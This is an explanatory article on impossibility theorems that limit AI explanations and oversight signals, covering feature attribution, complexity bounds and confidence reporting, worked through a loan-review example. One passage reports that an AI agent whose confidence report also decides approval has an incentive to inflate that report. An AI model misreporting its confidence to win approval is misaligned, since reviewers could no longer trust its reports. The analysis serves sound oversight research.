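# Impossibility results for AI explanations and oversight signals

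## What are explanations and oversight signals supposed to do, and what does an impossibility theorem prove?

An impossibility theorem about AI oversight proves that several properties an overseer would want in an explanation or score cannot all hold at once. Such theorems matter because a large neural network is a very long list of numbers that nobody can check by reading. The people responsible for the network rely instead on oversight signals: explanations, risk scores, stated confidences, alarms from monitoring software, and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

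Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to handle loan applications. The agent proposes to refuse one applicant, and a human reviewer must approve the refusal before it goes out. The reviewer sees a risk score that puts the applicant's chance of default at 30%. An attribution next to the score breaks it down: the average applicant scores 12%, this applicant's debts add 15 points, a low income adds 6, and nine years in the same job subtract 3. The agent also reports 90% confidence that a later audit would uphold the refusal.

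The reviewer wants this screen to have several properties, called desiderata, each of which seems modest. The attribution should be short enough to read in a minute, and faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model does. It should also be stable, so retraining the model on the same data shouldn't switch the main reason for the refusal from debts to income. The risk score should mean the same thing for every group of applicants, and its mistakes shouldn't fall mostly on one group. The agent should state its confidence honestly even when a lower number would mean losing approval.

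Which properties of an explanation matter most depends on its purpose. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state what an explanation is for (debugging, auditing, supporting a decision) before they judge its quality. Practice falls short of this. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6% used feature attribution, but 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either never tested faithfulness or assumed it. Most respondents still found explanations at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to respond.

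### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. The simplest candidate is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the given input. For a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients, which are the same at every input. For a neural network, the slopes can mislead badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attribution for x is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

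Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. Write F for the model, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution to feature i is then

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance travelled, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. This always works out: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method does need a baseline, though. For images Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black one. It is less obvious what the black image of a loan applicant would be.

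*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reaches a similar sum in a different way. SHAP starts with the model's average prediction, when none of the applicant's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. The size of a change can depend on the order, since income may affect the prediction less once the debts are known, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The results are Shapley values, an idea from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution has three properties at once: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit.

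The "expected prediction" depends on how the method fills in the income while it is still unknown. The method can draw on all applicants, or only on those with debts similar to this applicant's. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two options agree only when the features are independent, which incomes and debts are not.

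SHAP and Integrated Gradients have additive completeness, which means the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline. If the baseline is a single input, that average is the model's output on that input. The loan attribution is also additively complete, since 15 + 6 − 3 = 18, the number of percentage points between 12% and 30%. Papers usually call this property "completeness", or sometimes "efficiency", as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes.

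Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can both add up to the correct total and still divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with both at 0 in the baseline and the input at (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of that rise to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second of the two is switched to its input value, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.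 They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that a ranking or heatmap means little unless its author reports them.

### Risk scores and stated confidence

A risk score is calibrated if, among cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. For example, about 30% of the applicants who score 30% should default. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores distinguish between applicants. If 12% of all applicants default, giving everyone a score of 12% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point about weather forecasts that repeat the historical average. They call the missing quality sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are.

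The 12% is a base rate, the fraction of cases in a group that are positive. Two groups of applicants can have different base rates, and the theorems on fair risk scores depend on that difference.

For the agent's stated confidence the worry is honesty. The standard tool is a strictly proper scoring rule, a payment for a probability report whose expected value is highest only when the report equals the reporter's true belief. The best-known one is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it charges the reporter (r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Gneiting and Raftery write it as a reward and sum over both outcomes, which flips the sign and doubles the size but changes nothing else.)

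Suppose the reporter believes an event has probability 0.7, and the penalty for reporting r is (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r². Reporting 0.7 gives 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, and so does reporting 0.5. In general, if the reporter's true belief is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting increases it by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. A penalty of |r − y| encourages the reporter to feign certainty, though it looks just as reasonable. With the same belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, which is the lowest possible.

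In the lending case, the reviewer also uses the confidence report to decide whether the refusal goes out. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies this arrangement, in which a scoring rule rewards accuracy and an approval rule uses the same report to decide whether the agent may act. An agent that gains from approval then has a reason to inflate its report, which it would not have under the Brier score alone.

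### How to read an impossibility theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is the model for impossibility theorems. It shows that, with more than two alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, and making nobody a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) stresses that each condition looks mild on its own.

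Impossibility theorems about AI explanations and oversight signals fix a class of models and a set of exact requirements, then derive a contradiction for some or all members of the class. What they prove depends heavily on words like "some", "all" and "at least one". Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any explanation substantially simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. That input might never occur in practice. The theorem rules out perfect agreement, but by itself it doesn't show how often the explanation and the model differ.

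The class of models a theorem covers matters as much. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can reveal how a model responds to changes in its input. Its results require a class rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet and linear models don't. Even when the class contains neural networks, such a theorem shows only that the signal fails on some models in the class. The lender's network may not be one of them, but the reviewer needs some further reason to believe that.

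An impossibility theorem can show that every method fails on some model or, more strongly, that every method fails on the same model. The weaker result leaves open that two methods fail on different models, in which case running both would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the stronger result for all methods that have additive completeness and linearity (roughly, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function). A single model can make all such methods with the same baseline return the same number for a feature, whatever the model does near the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both belong to this family, so a reviewer cannot count on one to catch the other's mistakes.

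An impossibility theorem can concern the worst case or the average case. Bilodeau and colleagues grade a test by its worst result over all the models considered, so a test that gets one model in a million wrong can score zero despite being nearly perfect on average. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding and add an average-case result. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. An average-case theorem is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it needs a distribution to average over. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of networks that training produces on real data, so experiments have to provide much of the evidence on this question.

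### Four ways out

A contradiction disappears once something in the theorem's set-up changes, and an overseer has four things to change.

The bluntest response to an impossibility theorem is to drop a requirement. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of correlated features. They propose averaging attributions over many retrained models and allowing ties. This makes the ranking stable, but the reviewer no longer gets a single "main reason" when two features tie for first place.

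Another option is to accept an approximate explanation. One that matches the model on 99% of applications may be short and good enough, unless the problems occur in the other 1%.

An overseer can also narrow the class of models or the range of questions. The lender could use a linear model, though it might be less accurate. Or the reviewer could ask only about tiny changes to a feature. For such changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Answers about tiny changes would be of little help to an applicant who wants to know the effect of a $10,000 raise.

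The last option is a richer output or a better instrument. In Arrow's problem, this means letting people grade the alternatives instead of only ranking them. For the loan model, it could mean rerunning the model with a different income, the kind of direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Such querying requires access to the model, computing time, and a question specific enough to test.

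### Words that change meaning between papers

Three of the commonest words in this literature have no fixed sense.

| Word | Where | Meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Sundararajan and colleagues | The attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline |
| Complete | Caraker and colleagues | The ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties |
| Complete | Moshkovitz and colleagues | The explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use |
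| Faithful | Lundberg and Lee, on an older method called LIME | The explanation has a small error on inputs near the one in question |
| Faithful | Caraker and colleagues | The ranking reflects the model it describes |
| Calibrated | Gneiting and Raftery | The forecasts are statistically consistent with what happens |
| Calibrated | Lovén and Tarkoma | Each report equals the reporter's own probability |

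"Full ranking" is a safer name for the property that Caraker and colleagues call completeness, and "pointwise calibration" is a safer name for calibration in Lovén and Tarkoma's sense. Reports can be calibrated in the ordinary sense without being pointwise calibrated. Suppose half the applicants have a 10% chance of default and half have a 30% chance, and the reporter knows which is which but reports 20% for everyone. About 20% of them default, so the reports are calibrated in the ordinary sense, but none matches what the reporter believes.

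The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to explanation methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. It shows that, for rich enough classes of models, using the output of these methods to infer how a model behaves near an input is not guaranteed to work better than random guessing. Even specialists can misstate this result, as Caraker and colleagues do when they summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". A reader who believed this summary would wrongly conclude that SHAP must violate one of its own axioms.

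## Can an explanation be both short and completely faithful?

An explanation that matches a model on every possible input cannot be shorter than the model's shortest exact description. If the model has no short exact description, an overseer has to choose between brevity and complete faithfulness. Faithfulness here means that the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, so an explanation has to be something a person or a computer can apply to new inputs, such as a list of rules or a small decision tree.

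The exact version of this result is close to a tautology, and most of it does not apply to an overseer who can accept occasional errors. The more important questions are how much a small tolerance for error can shorten the explanation and where the errors occur.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but its complexity is tiny because a single line of code prints it. A string of two million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than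 one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

The choice of programming language hardly matters, since a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed length to the program. More seriously, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

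### The complexity gap theorem

The complexity K(f) of a model f is the length of the shortest program that returns the model's output on every input. Rao's result from *The Limits of AI Explainability* is called the complexity gap theorem. By this theorem, an explanation g must differ from f on some input if its complexity K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant.

To prove this, suppose g agreed with f everywhere. Then f and g would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would therefore be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

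The theorem is nearly true by definition, since K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description of a model. It is still useful because it identifies K(f), rather than the number of parameters, as the quantity that matters. The two can differ greatly. For example, the rules of chess, the training code and the random seed together exactly describe a chess network that learned only by playing against itself, if the training run is repeatable. They may take up far less space than the network's weights, but nobody would understand its play by reading them. A short exact description can therefore exist and be of no help to an overseer.

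The theorem's lower bound on error is also weak. Rao shows that the worst error over all inputs is at least the smallest possible distance between the model's output and a different output. For approve-or-refuse decisions, this means the explanation gets at least one input wrong. For a score that can take any real value, other outputs can be arbitrarily close to the model's, so the bound is zero.

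### Many inputs, or only a few nearby

Rao also considers explanations that may err by up to δ on every input. Suppose the model has d inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Cut the range of each input into m equal parts, which makes mᵈ cells, and let the explanation be a table of the model's output at the centre of each cell. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the table errs by at most L√d/(2m). Setting m to L√d/(2δ), rounded up, keeps the error within δ. For a fixed number of inputs, the length of the table is on the order of

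(L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ)

where the logarithm accounts for the digits in each entry. The length grows polynomially as the tolerance shrinks, but exponentially with the number of inputs. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs need 8² = 64 cells. Ten inputs need 16¹⁰, which is about a trillion.

Rao uses this upper bound to account for why models with many inputs are hard to explain, but it only shows that a table of that length is enough. A linear model with ten inputs, for example, needs only 11 numbers. Rao's companion lower bound is meant to hold for every Lipschitz function, but it can't be right as stated, because a constant function is Lipschitz and takes one number to explain.

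A counting argument does give a lower bound for some functions. If we divide the input space into cells of width 2δ/L, we can construct functions with a bump of height δ in each cell, pointing either up or down. An explanation with error below δ has to get the direction of every bump right. There are (L/2δ)ᵈ bumps, so most functions of this kind need about that many bits, which is nearly 10 million in the ten-input example. The length of the explanation therefore does grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but only for functions whose behaviour in one region cannot be predicted from their behaviour elsewhere. Trained networks are presumably different, because they can generalise from their training data to new cases.

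Real data also tend to occupy only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, the exponent falls to the dimension of that set. With 1,000 features and data close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10. But the overseer then has no assurance about inputs that don't resemble the data.

A local explanation covers only the inputs near one case, such as a single loan applicant. It can be far shorter than a global explanation of the same accuracy, and it never has to be longer, because the global explanation also works for those nearby inputs. In the ten-input example, a box around the applicant that spans a tenth of each input's range needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells instead of a trillion.

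Rao goes further and bounds the length of a local explanation by a multiple of log(Lr/δ), where r is the radius of the region. The argument works when r is at most δ/L, because the model's output then stays within δ of its value at the centre, so giving that value is accurate enough. For larger regions, Rao relies on a short program that looks up the right value for each part of the region. But the program has to store those values, and in general their number again grows exponentially with d.

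Even where the logarithmic bound holds, it is of little use to a reviewer. Suppose the applicant's risk score can change by up to 2 percentage points for every $1,000 of income, and the tolerance is 1 point. The region then extends $500 above and below the applicant's income, and the whole explanation is "about 30%", with no mention of debts or income.

### The quadrilemma of Suzuki and Wang

A short, complete explanation is easy to find for a bad model or a trivial task. In slides on their result, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". One line explains the chatbot completely, but the chatbot is useless. A program that only has to repeat the user's prompt does its task perfectly and is just as easy to explain. A capable chatbot's code and weights explain it completely, but in a form that nobody can read.

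Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable. They call this a "quadrilemma", since at least one of the four conditions has to be given up.

Write Q(y|x) for the probability that the AI gives answer y to prompt x. The perplexity of an answer is 1/Q(y|x), and its logarithm measures in bits how unexpected the answer is to the AI. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits. A good AI has low log perplexity on the answers that its environment calls for. The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer y when given the prompt x. Finally, an explanation eₓ is completely faithful for prompt x if a fixed program can recover the AI's probabilities from it to any precision.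 The theorem is then

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of e_X] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] − small terms

where E is the average over prompts and answers in the environment, lengths are in bits, and the small terms are a constant and a logarithm of the explanation's length. If the environment is complex, either the perplexity is high or the explanation is long.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for the right answer. The explanation yields the AI's probability for every possible answer. A standard code then assigns short labels to likely answers and long labels to unlikely ones, so that an answer with probability Q has a label of about −log Q bits. The explanation and the label together pin down the answer, and no program that does this can be shorter than C(y|x). (Suzuki and Wang note that the same proof covers a network's internal states if they count as part of its output.)

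Suzuki and Wang's theorem uses length in place of a definition of interpretability, because people can't understand an explanation that is too long to read. An interpretable explanation must therefore be short, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. This includes explanations that are long but regular, since a short program could generate such a text and would itself be a short explanation.

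They estimate that someone reading around the clock at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A 7-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, but its weights take up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits each, which would take about seven years to read at that rate.

C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer, because a program can simply contain the answer and print it. A 500-word answer takes up about 20,000 bits, so the inequality can't require the explanation for that prompt to be much longer than 500 words, or two minutes' reading. If the AI always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the answer itself is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, and it may well be short, but the reviewer already has it.

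Explaining the whole AI is harder, as applying the inequality to many questions at once shows. Suppose an AI gives the right seven-digit phone number for each of a million people, and the numbers are random. Each number takes about 23 bits, so a complete explanation of the AI needs about 23 million bits and is in effect the phone directory. An AI that multiplies seven-digit numbers can answer far more questions, but one page on long multiplication explains all its answers. Kolmogorov complexity already accounts for reused structure, since a program can call the same subroutine any number of times. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang therefore still hold when structure is reused, but the length they require may be far below the size of the model.

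Complexity that comes from pure chance doesn't lengthen the explanation either. The best possible predictor of fair coin flips gives heads and tails equal probability, and that description explains it completely. The predictor's perplexity is high enough to satisfy the inequality however short the explanation is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge more generally that if one replaces the complexity of the environment with its entropy, a measure of its randomness, the inequality puts no limit on the length of the explanation.

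The quadrilemma therefore applies most strongly to answers that are fixed but arbitrary, like phone numbers. Nobody knows how much of a chatbot's work resembles looking up phone numbers and how much resembles multiplication. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program handles language well, since text generation was poor until large models arrived. That is suggestive, but text generation would also have been poor if a short program existed and was very hard to find.

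### Allowing small errors

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most applications should give up complete faithfulness. They leave open how long an approximately faithful explanation has to be.

Sometimes an explanation can be short if it is allowed a tiny average error. Suppose the lender's model follows a one-page rule, apart from 100,000 arbitrary exceptions among 100 million possible applications. An exact description must also identify the exceptions, which takes about 1.1 million bits, or more than 50 pages. The one-page rule alone matches the model on 99.9% of possible applications.

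Other functions have no such rule. Rao considers a function that assigns a random yes or no to every input, and argues that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This claim is too strong, because storing just over half the table and guessing the rest brings the error below a quarter. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

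Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how deep a decision tree of simple tests must be to approximate a yes-or-no concept. They show that if an even slightly informative guarantee on the depth exists, one fixed depth is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy. A tree of that depth could still be too large for a person to follow.

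Experiments on this question are scarce. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) reports one on symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits the data. The formulas had between 3 and 17 components, and the more complex ones needed somewhat richer verbal explanations to be conveyed faithfully. The correlation was only 0.28, so the complexity of the formula accounted for about 8% of the variation in the richness of the explanations. Formulas this small are a poor test of theorems about large models. The paper also reports that 90% of the explanation runs succeeded on a data set where some formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation in the data. This finding is more useful, because an overseer needs an accurate description of a bad model to notice that it is bad.

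A small average error can grow if rare cases become more common. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose that predictions made from the explanation have an average loss within ε₀ of the model's, but that in some region their loss is at least δ higher than the model's. If a fraction λ of new cases comes from that region and the rest from the usual mix, the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε₀.

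Freelancers might be 2% of the lender's applicants, and the one-page rule might be wrong about half of them and right about everyone else. Its overall error is then 1%. If a campaign aimed at freelancers starts to bring in a fifth of applications, the error rises to at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01, or 9%. Before relying on a 99% match, the lender should check which applicants the rule gets wrong.

The lender could also let the one-page rule make the decisions. The explanation would then be completely faithful, because it would be the model, but the decisions might be less accurate. Suzuki and Wang prove that this loss of accuracy can be tiny. In some environments, the exact probabilities take an arbitrarily long program to describe, yet an AI with a short, complete explanation comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance. They construct such an environment from a simple one by moving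 a tiny amount of probability between two answers, one of which is extremely complicated to specify. The lender can check whether its own case is similar by comparing the rule and the model on past loans.

### What follows for law

Rao uses the complexity gap to derive a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no set of rules can permit AI of unlimited capability while also ensuring explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. The argument assumes a limit on how long an explanation a person can follow. Some permitted model will be more complex than that limit, so every explanation people can understand must differ from the model somewhere.

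This argument works only if "negligible error" refers to error on the worst possible input, so it doesn't apply to a law that requires a low average error. Rao also asserts that the unavoidable error becomes more serious as models grow more complex, but the bound depends only on how far apart the possible outputs are. A capable model also isn't necessarily complex, since the chess network may have a short exact description however well it plays.

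The theorem implies that no one could satisfy a law demanding, for every model, a readable explanation that is right on every input. Existing laws are vaguer. The EU's data protection regulation refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in Babic and Cohen, 2024), and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. Rao suggests that Article 13 may contradict itself when applied to complex models, but that would follow only if a court read it as requiring exact explanations.

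Rao's practical advice is sounder than the theorem. Rao recommends that a rule about explanations set limits on both length and error, with less error allowed in riskier uses, and cover only the inputs that matter for the explanation's purpose. Rao also wants regulators to assess whether a requirement is feasible before they impose it. They can show that it is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it, but they often can't show that it is infeasible, because nobody can compute the model's Kolmogorov complexity. So a company that says its model has no short and accurate explanation can't rely on the theorem alone, and a regulator would be right to ask what the company has tried.

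## Can feature attributions tell an overseer how a nonlinear model will respond to a change?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions are an unreliable guide to how a nonlinear model's output would respond to a change in the input. On some models, using them to predict the response is no better than tossing a coin. An explanation that isn't completely faithful should still get the important part of the model's behaviour right, and for overseers that is often the response to change. A refused loan applicant wants to know whether a $10,000 raise would help, and a reviewer may want to know whether a different postcode would have changed the decision. Even if the attribution for low income is "adds 6 points" to a risk score, a higher income might leave the score unchanged or raise it further.

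Fortunately, anyone who can run the model can often answer such questions directly, by changing the input and looking at the new output.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the overseer's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that a $10,000 raise would not lower the applicant's score, and the alternative that it would lower the score by at least 5 points. The overseer looks at the attribution and picks one. Sensitivity is the probability of picking the alternative when it is true, and specificity is the probability of picking the null when the null is true. Many possible models satisfy each hypothesis, so each probability is calculated for the model on which the overseer does worst.

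An overseer who ignores the attribution and picks the alternative with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem covers attribution methods with additive completeness and linearity, applied to a rich enough class of models. Whatever rule the overseer uses to read such an attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. This includes rules that look only at the sign or the ranking, and it would include a second neural network trained to interpret the attributions of the first.

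The reason lies in what the two properties require. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, together they fix the attribution to feature j:

φⱼ(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where fⱼ is the feature's function, xⱼ is its value at the input, and E is the average over the baseline. The formula contains the function's value at one point and its average over many. It doesn't contain the function's value at $10,000 more.

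Suppose a risk score depends only on income, and the applicant earns $50,000. Half the applicants in the baseline earn between $40,000 and $60,000, with as many just above $50,000 as just below it. The other half have an average score of 14%. Here are three models that fit this description, each with a score that changes steadily between the incomes shown:

| Model | Score at $40,000 | Score at $50,000 | Score at $60,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of a $10,000 raise |
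|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | +8 points | None |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20% | +8 points | −10 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | 40% | +8 points | +10 points |

In all three, the middle half of applicants averages 30%, so the overall average is 22% and the attribution is 30 − 22 = 8 points. The reviewer sees the same score and attribution each time and cannot tell which model produced them.

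These models share an attribution because of their symmetry, but the proof doesn't require symmetry. For any two ways the model might behave near the input, we can adjust only its outputs elsewhere until the baseline average produces the same attribution in both cases. The overseer then has to pick the alternative with the same probability, p, for both models. If the alternative is true of one and the null is true of the other, sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p.

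The adjustment works only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. It also requires a class of models that can behave differently near the input than further away. Piecewise linear functions can do this, and so can neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A linear model can't, because its slope is the same everywhere.

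A feature attribution method can have both additive completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, but then it can't guarantee anything about how the model will respond to a change.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the bad models are freaks. A one-feature example suggests that they needn't be. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with the input at x = 1 and a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The output at the input is a − 1, and the average output on the baseline is 0.6a. With only one feature, additive completeness alone determines the attribution, which is

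(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. If a = 1, the attribution is −0.6 but the slope is +1. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises the output from 0 to 0.11, so an overseer who took the negative attribution to mean that raising x would lower the output would be wrong.

The attribution of −0.6 correctly measures the difference between the output at x = 1, which is 0, and the baseline average of 0.6. This is fine for a reviewer who wants to know how the case compares with the average, but the applicant wants to know how the output would respond to a change.

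The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time.

This figure depends heavily on the baseline. The sign is wrong 15% of the time when the baseline is the single point x = 0, and 47% of the time when the baseline is more spread out, with a mean square of 2. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so an overseer who doesn't know the baseline can't tell how much to trust the sign.

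### Experiments on trained networks

Trained networks differ from random polynomials, and training might avoid the troublesome cases. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks on tabular and image data, then used attributions to answer two practical questions. The recourse question was whether changing a feature in a given direction would move the output the way the person wants. The spurious-feature question was whether the output depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as an image's background.

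ROC curves of the results show how sensitivity rises as the overseer accepts more false alarms. An uninformative signal gives a diagonal line. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the input, did better in some tests. Neither has additive completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Both are also computed from the model's behaviour near the input, and the tests concerned that same region.

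The experiments are better evidence than the theorem about what an overseer should expect in practice, because an ROC curve counts successes over a sample of cases, while the theorem's result can depend on a single network where attributions fail. The experiments still cover only some data sets and two kinds of question, and attributions could work better on a lender's network. The lender can find out by changing the incomes of a few hundred past applicants, rerunning the model, and counting how often the attribution had the right sign, although the reruns themselves show how the model responds for those applicants.

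### When attributions do work

In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value. If an applicant earns $20,000 less than average and this adds 6 points to the score, each additional $1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.3 points, so a $10,000 raise would lower it by 3 points. The reviewer needs the average income as well as the attribution, because the attribution's sign alone can mislead. With the same coefficient, an applicant with an above-average income gets a negative attribution, although a raise would still lower the score.

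Christoph Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, uses linear models to argue that SHAP is closely related to what models do. He also shows that in an additive model, where each feature has its own function, SHAP values follow the right curve. This seems to contradict the theorem, since the three loan models above are also additive.

Molnar plots the SHAP values of many cases against the value of the feature, whereas a single attribution gives only one point on that curve. In an additive model, the baseline average is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one compares two applicants, and the difference between their attributions for income is the difference that income makes to the model's output. But plotting hundreds of attributions is an indirect way of querying the model. The plot is also harder to read when features interact, as Molnar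 acknowledges, because two applicants with the same income can then have different attributions for it.

An overseer who keeps the nonlinear model can instead ask about tiny changes, for which the plain gradient is reliable. How small the changes must be depends on the model. In the polynomial example with a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the slope is +1, which correctly implies that lowering x slightly will lower the output. The output falls to −0.25 at x = 0.5 but is back to 0 at x = 0, where extrapolating from the slope would give −1.

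### Querying the model

The most general remedy is to run the model on the changed input. To find out how a $10,000 raise would affect the score, the reviewer enters an income $10,000 higher and reads the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and argue that, once the overseer has defined a concrete task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

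The number of evaluations needed depends on how broad the question is. Checking a single raise takes one evaluation. Suppose the reviewer instead wants the score, to within 1 percentage point, at every income between $40,000 and $60,000. If the score changes by at most 2 points for each $1,000, one evaluation covers $500 on either side, so 20 evaluations are enough. Without some limit on how fast the score can change, no number of evaluations would be enough, because the score could jump between any two neighbouring incomes that were evaluated.

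Testing combinations of features takes more evaluations. A grid with 20 values per feature needs 400 evaluations for two features and about 10 trillion for ten. Random sampling avoids this growth if the reviewer will accept a statement about averages. About 740 randomly chosen changes are enough to estimate what share of changes would lead to approval, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features change at once. About 300 give a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a response that occurs in 1% of changes, and rarer responses take proportionally more.

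SHAP also takes a lot of compute. With 20 features there are about a million subsets to consider, and each requires an average over the baseline, so software usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. An overseer with enough compute for SHAP can often just run the model on the changed input.

A less obvious difficulty with querying is deciding which other inputs should change. A person who gets a raise may also pay off some debt, and then the model's output for the higher income alone would be the wrong prediction. The reviewer has to supply this knowledge, because the loan model has no information about what people do with their raises. Some combinations of inputs may also be so unusual that the model's output on them is of no practical interest.

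A search over queries can produce a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as $4,000 more income. The overseer can check it by running the model once on the changed input. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless, for instance if the change is a lower age for the applicant. It also applies only to the current model, which the lender may have retrained by the time the applicant's income has risen by $4,000.

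Choosing an explanation this way means starting from the question, but practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues more often started from the software. 52.9% said they chose their method partly for its ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% for its popularity, and only 29.4% for its rigorous research support.

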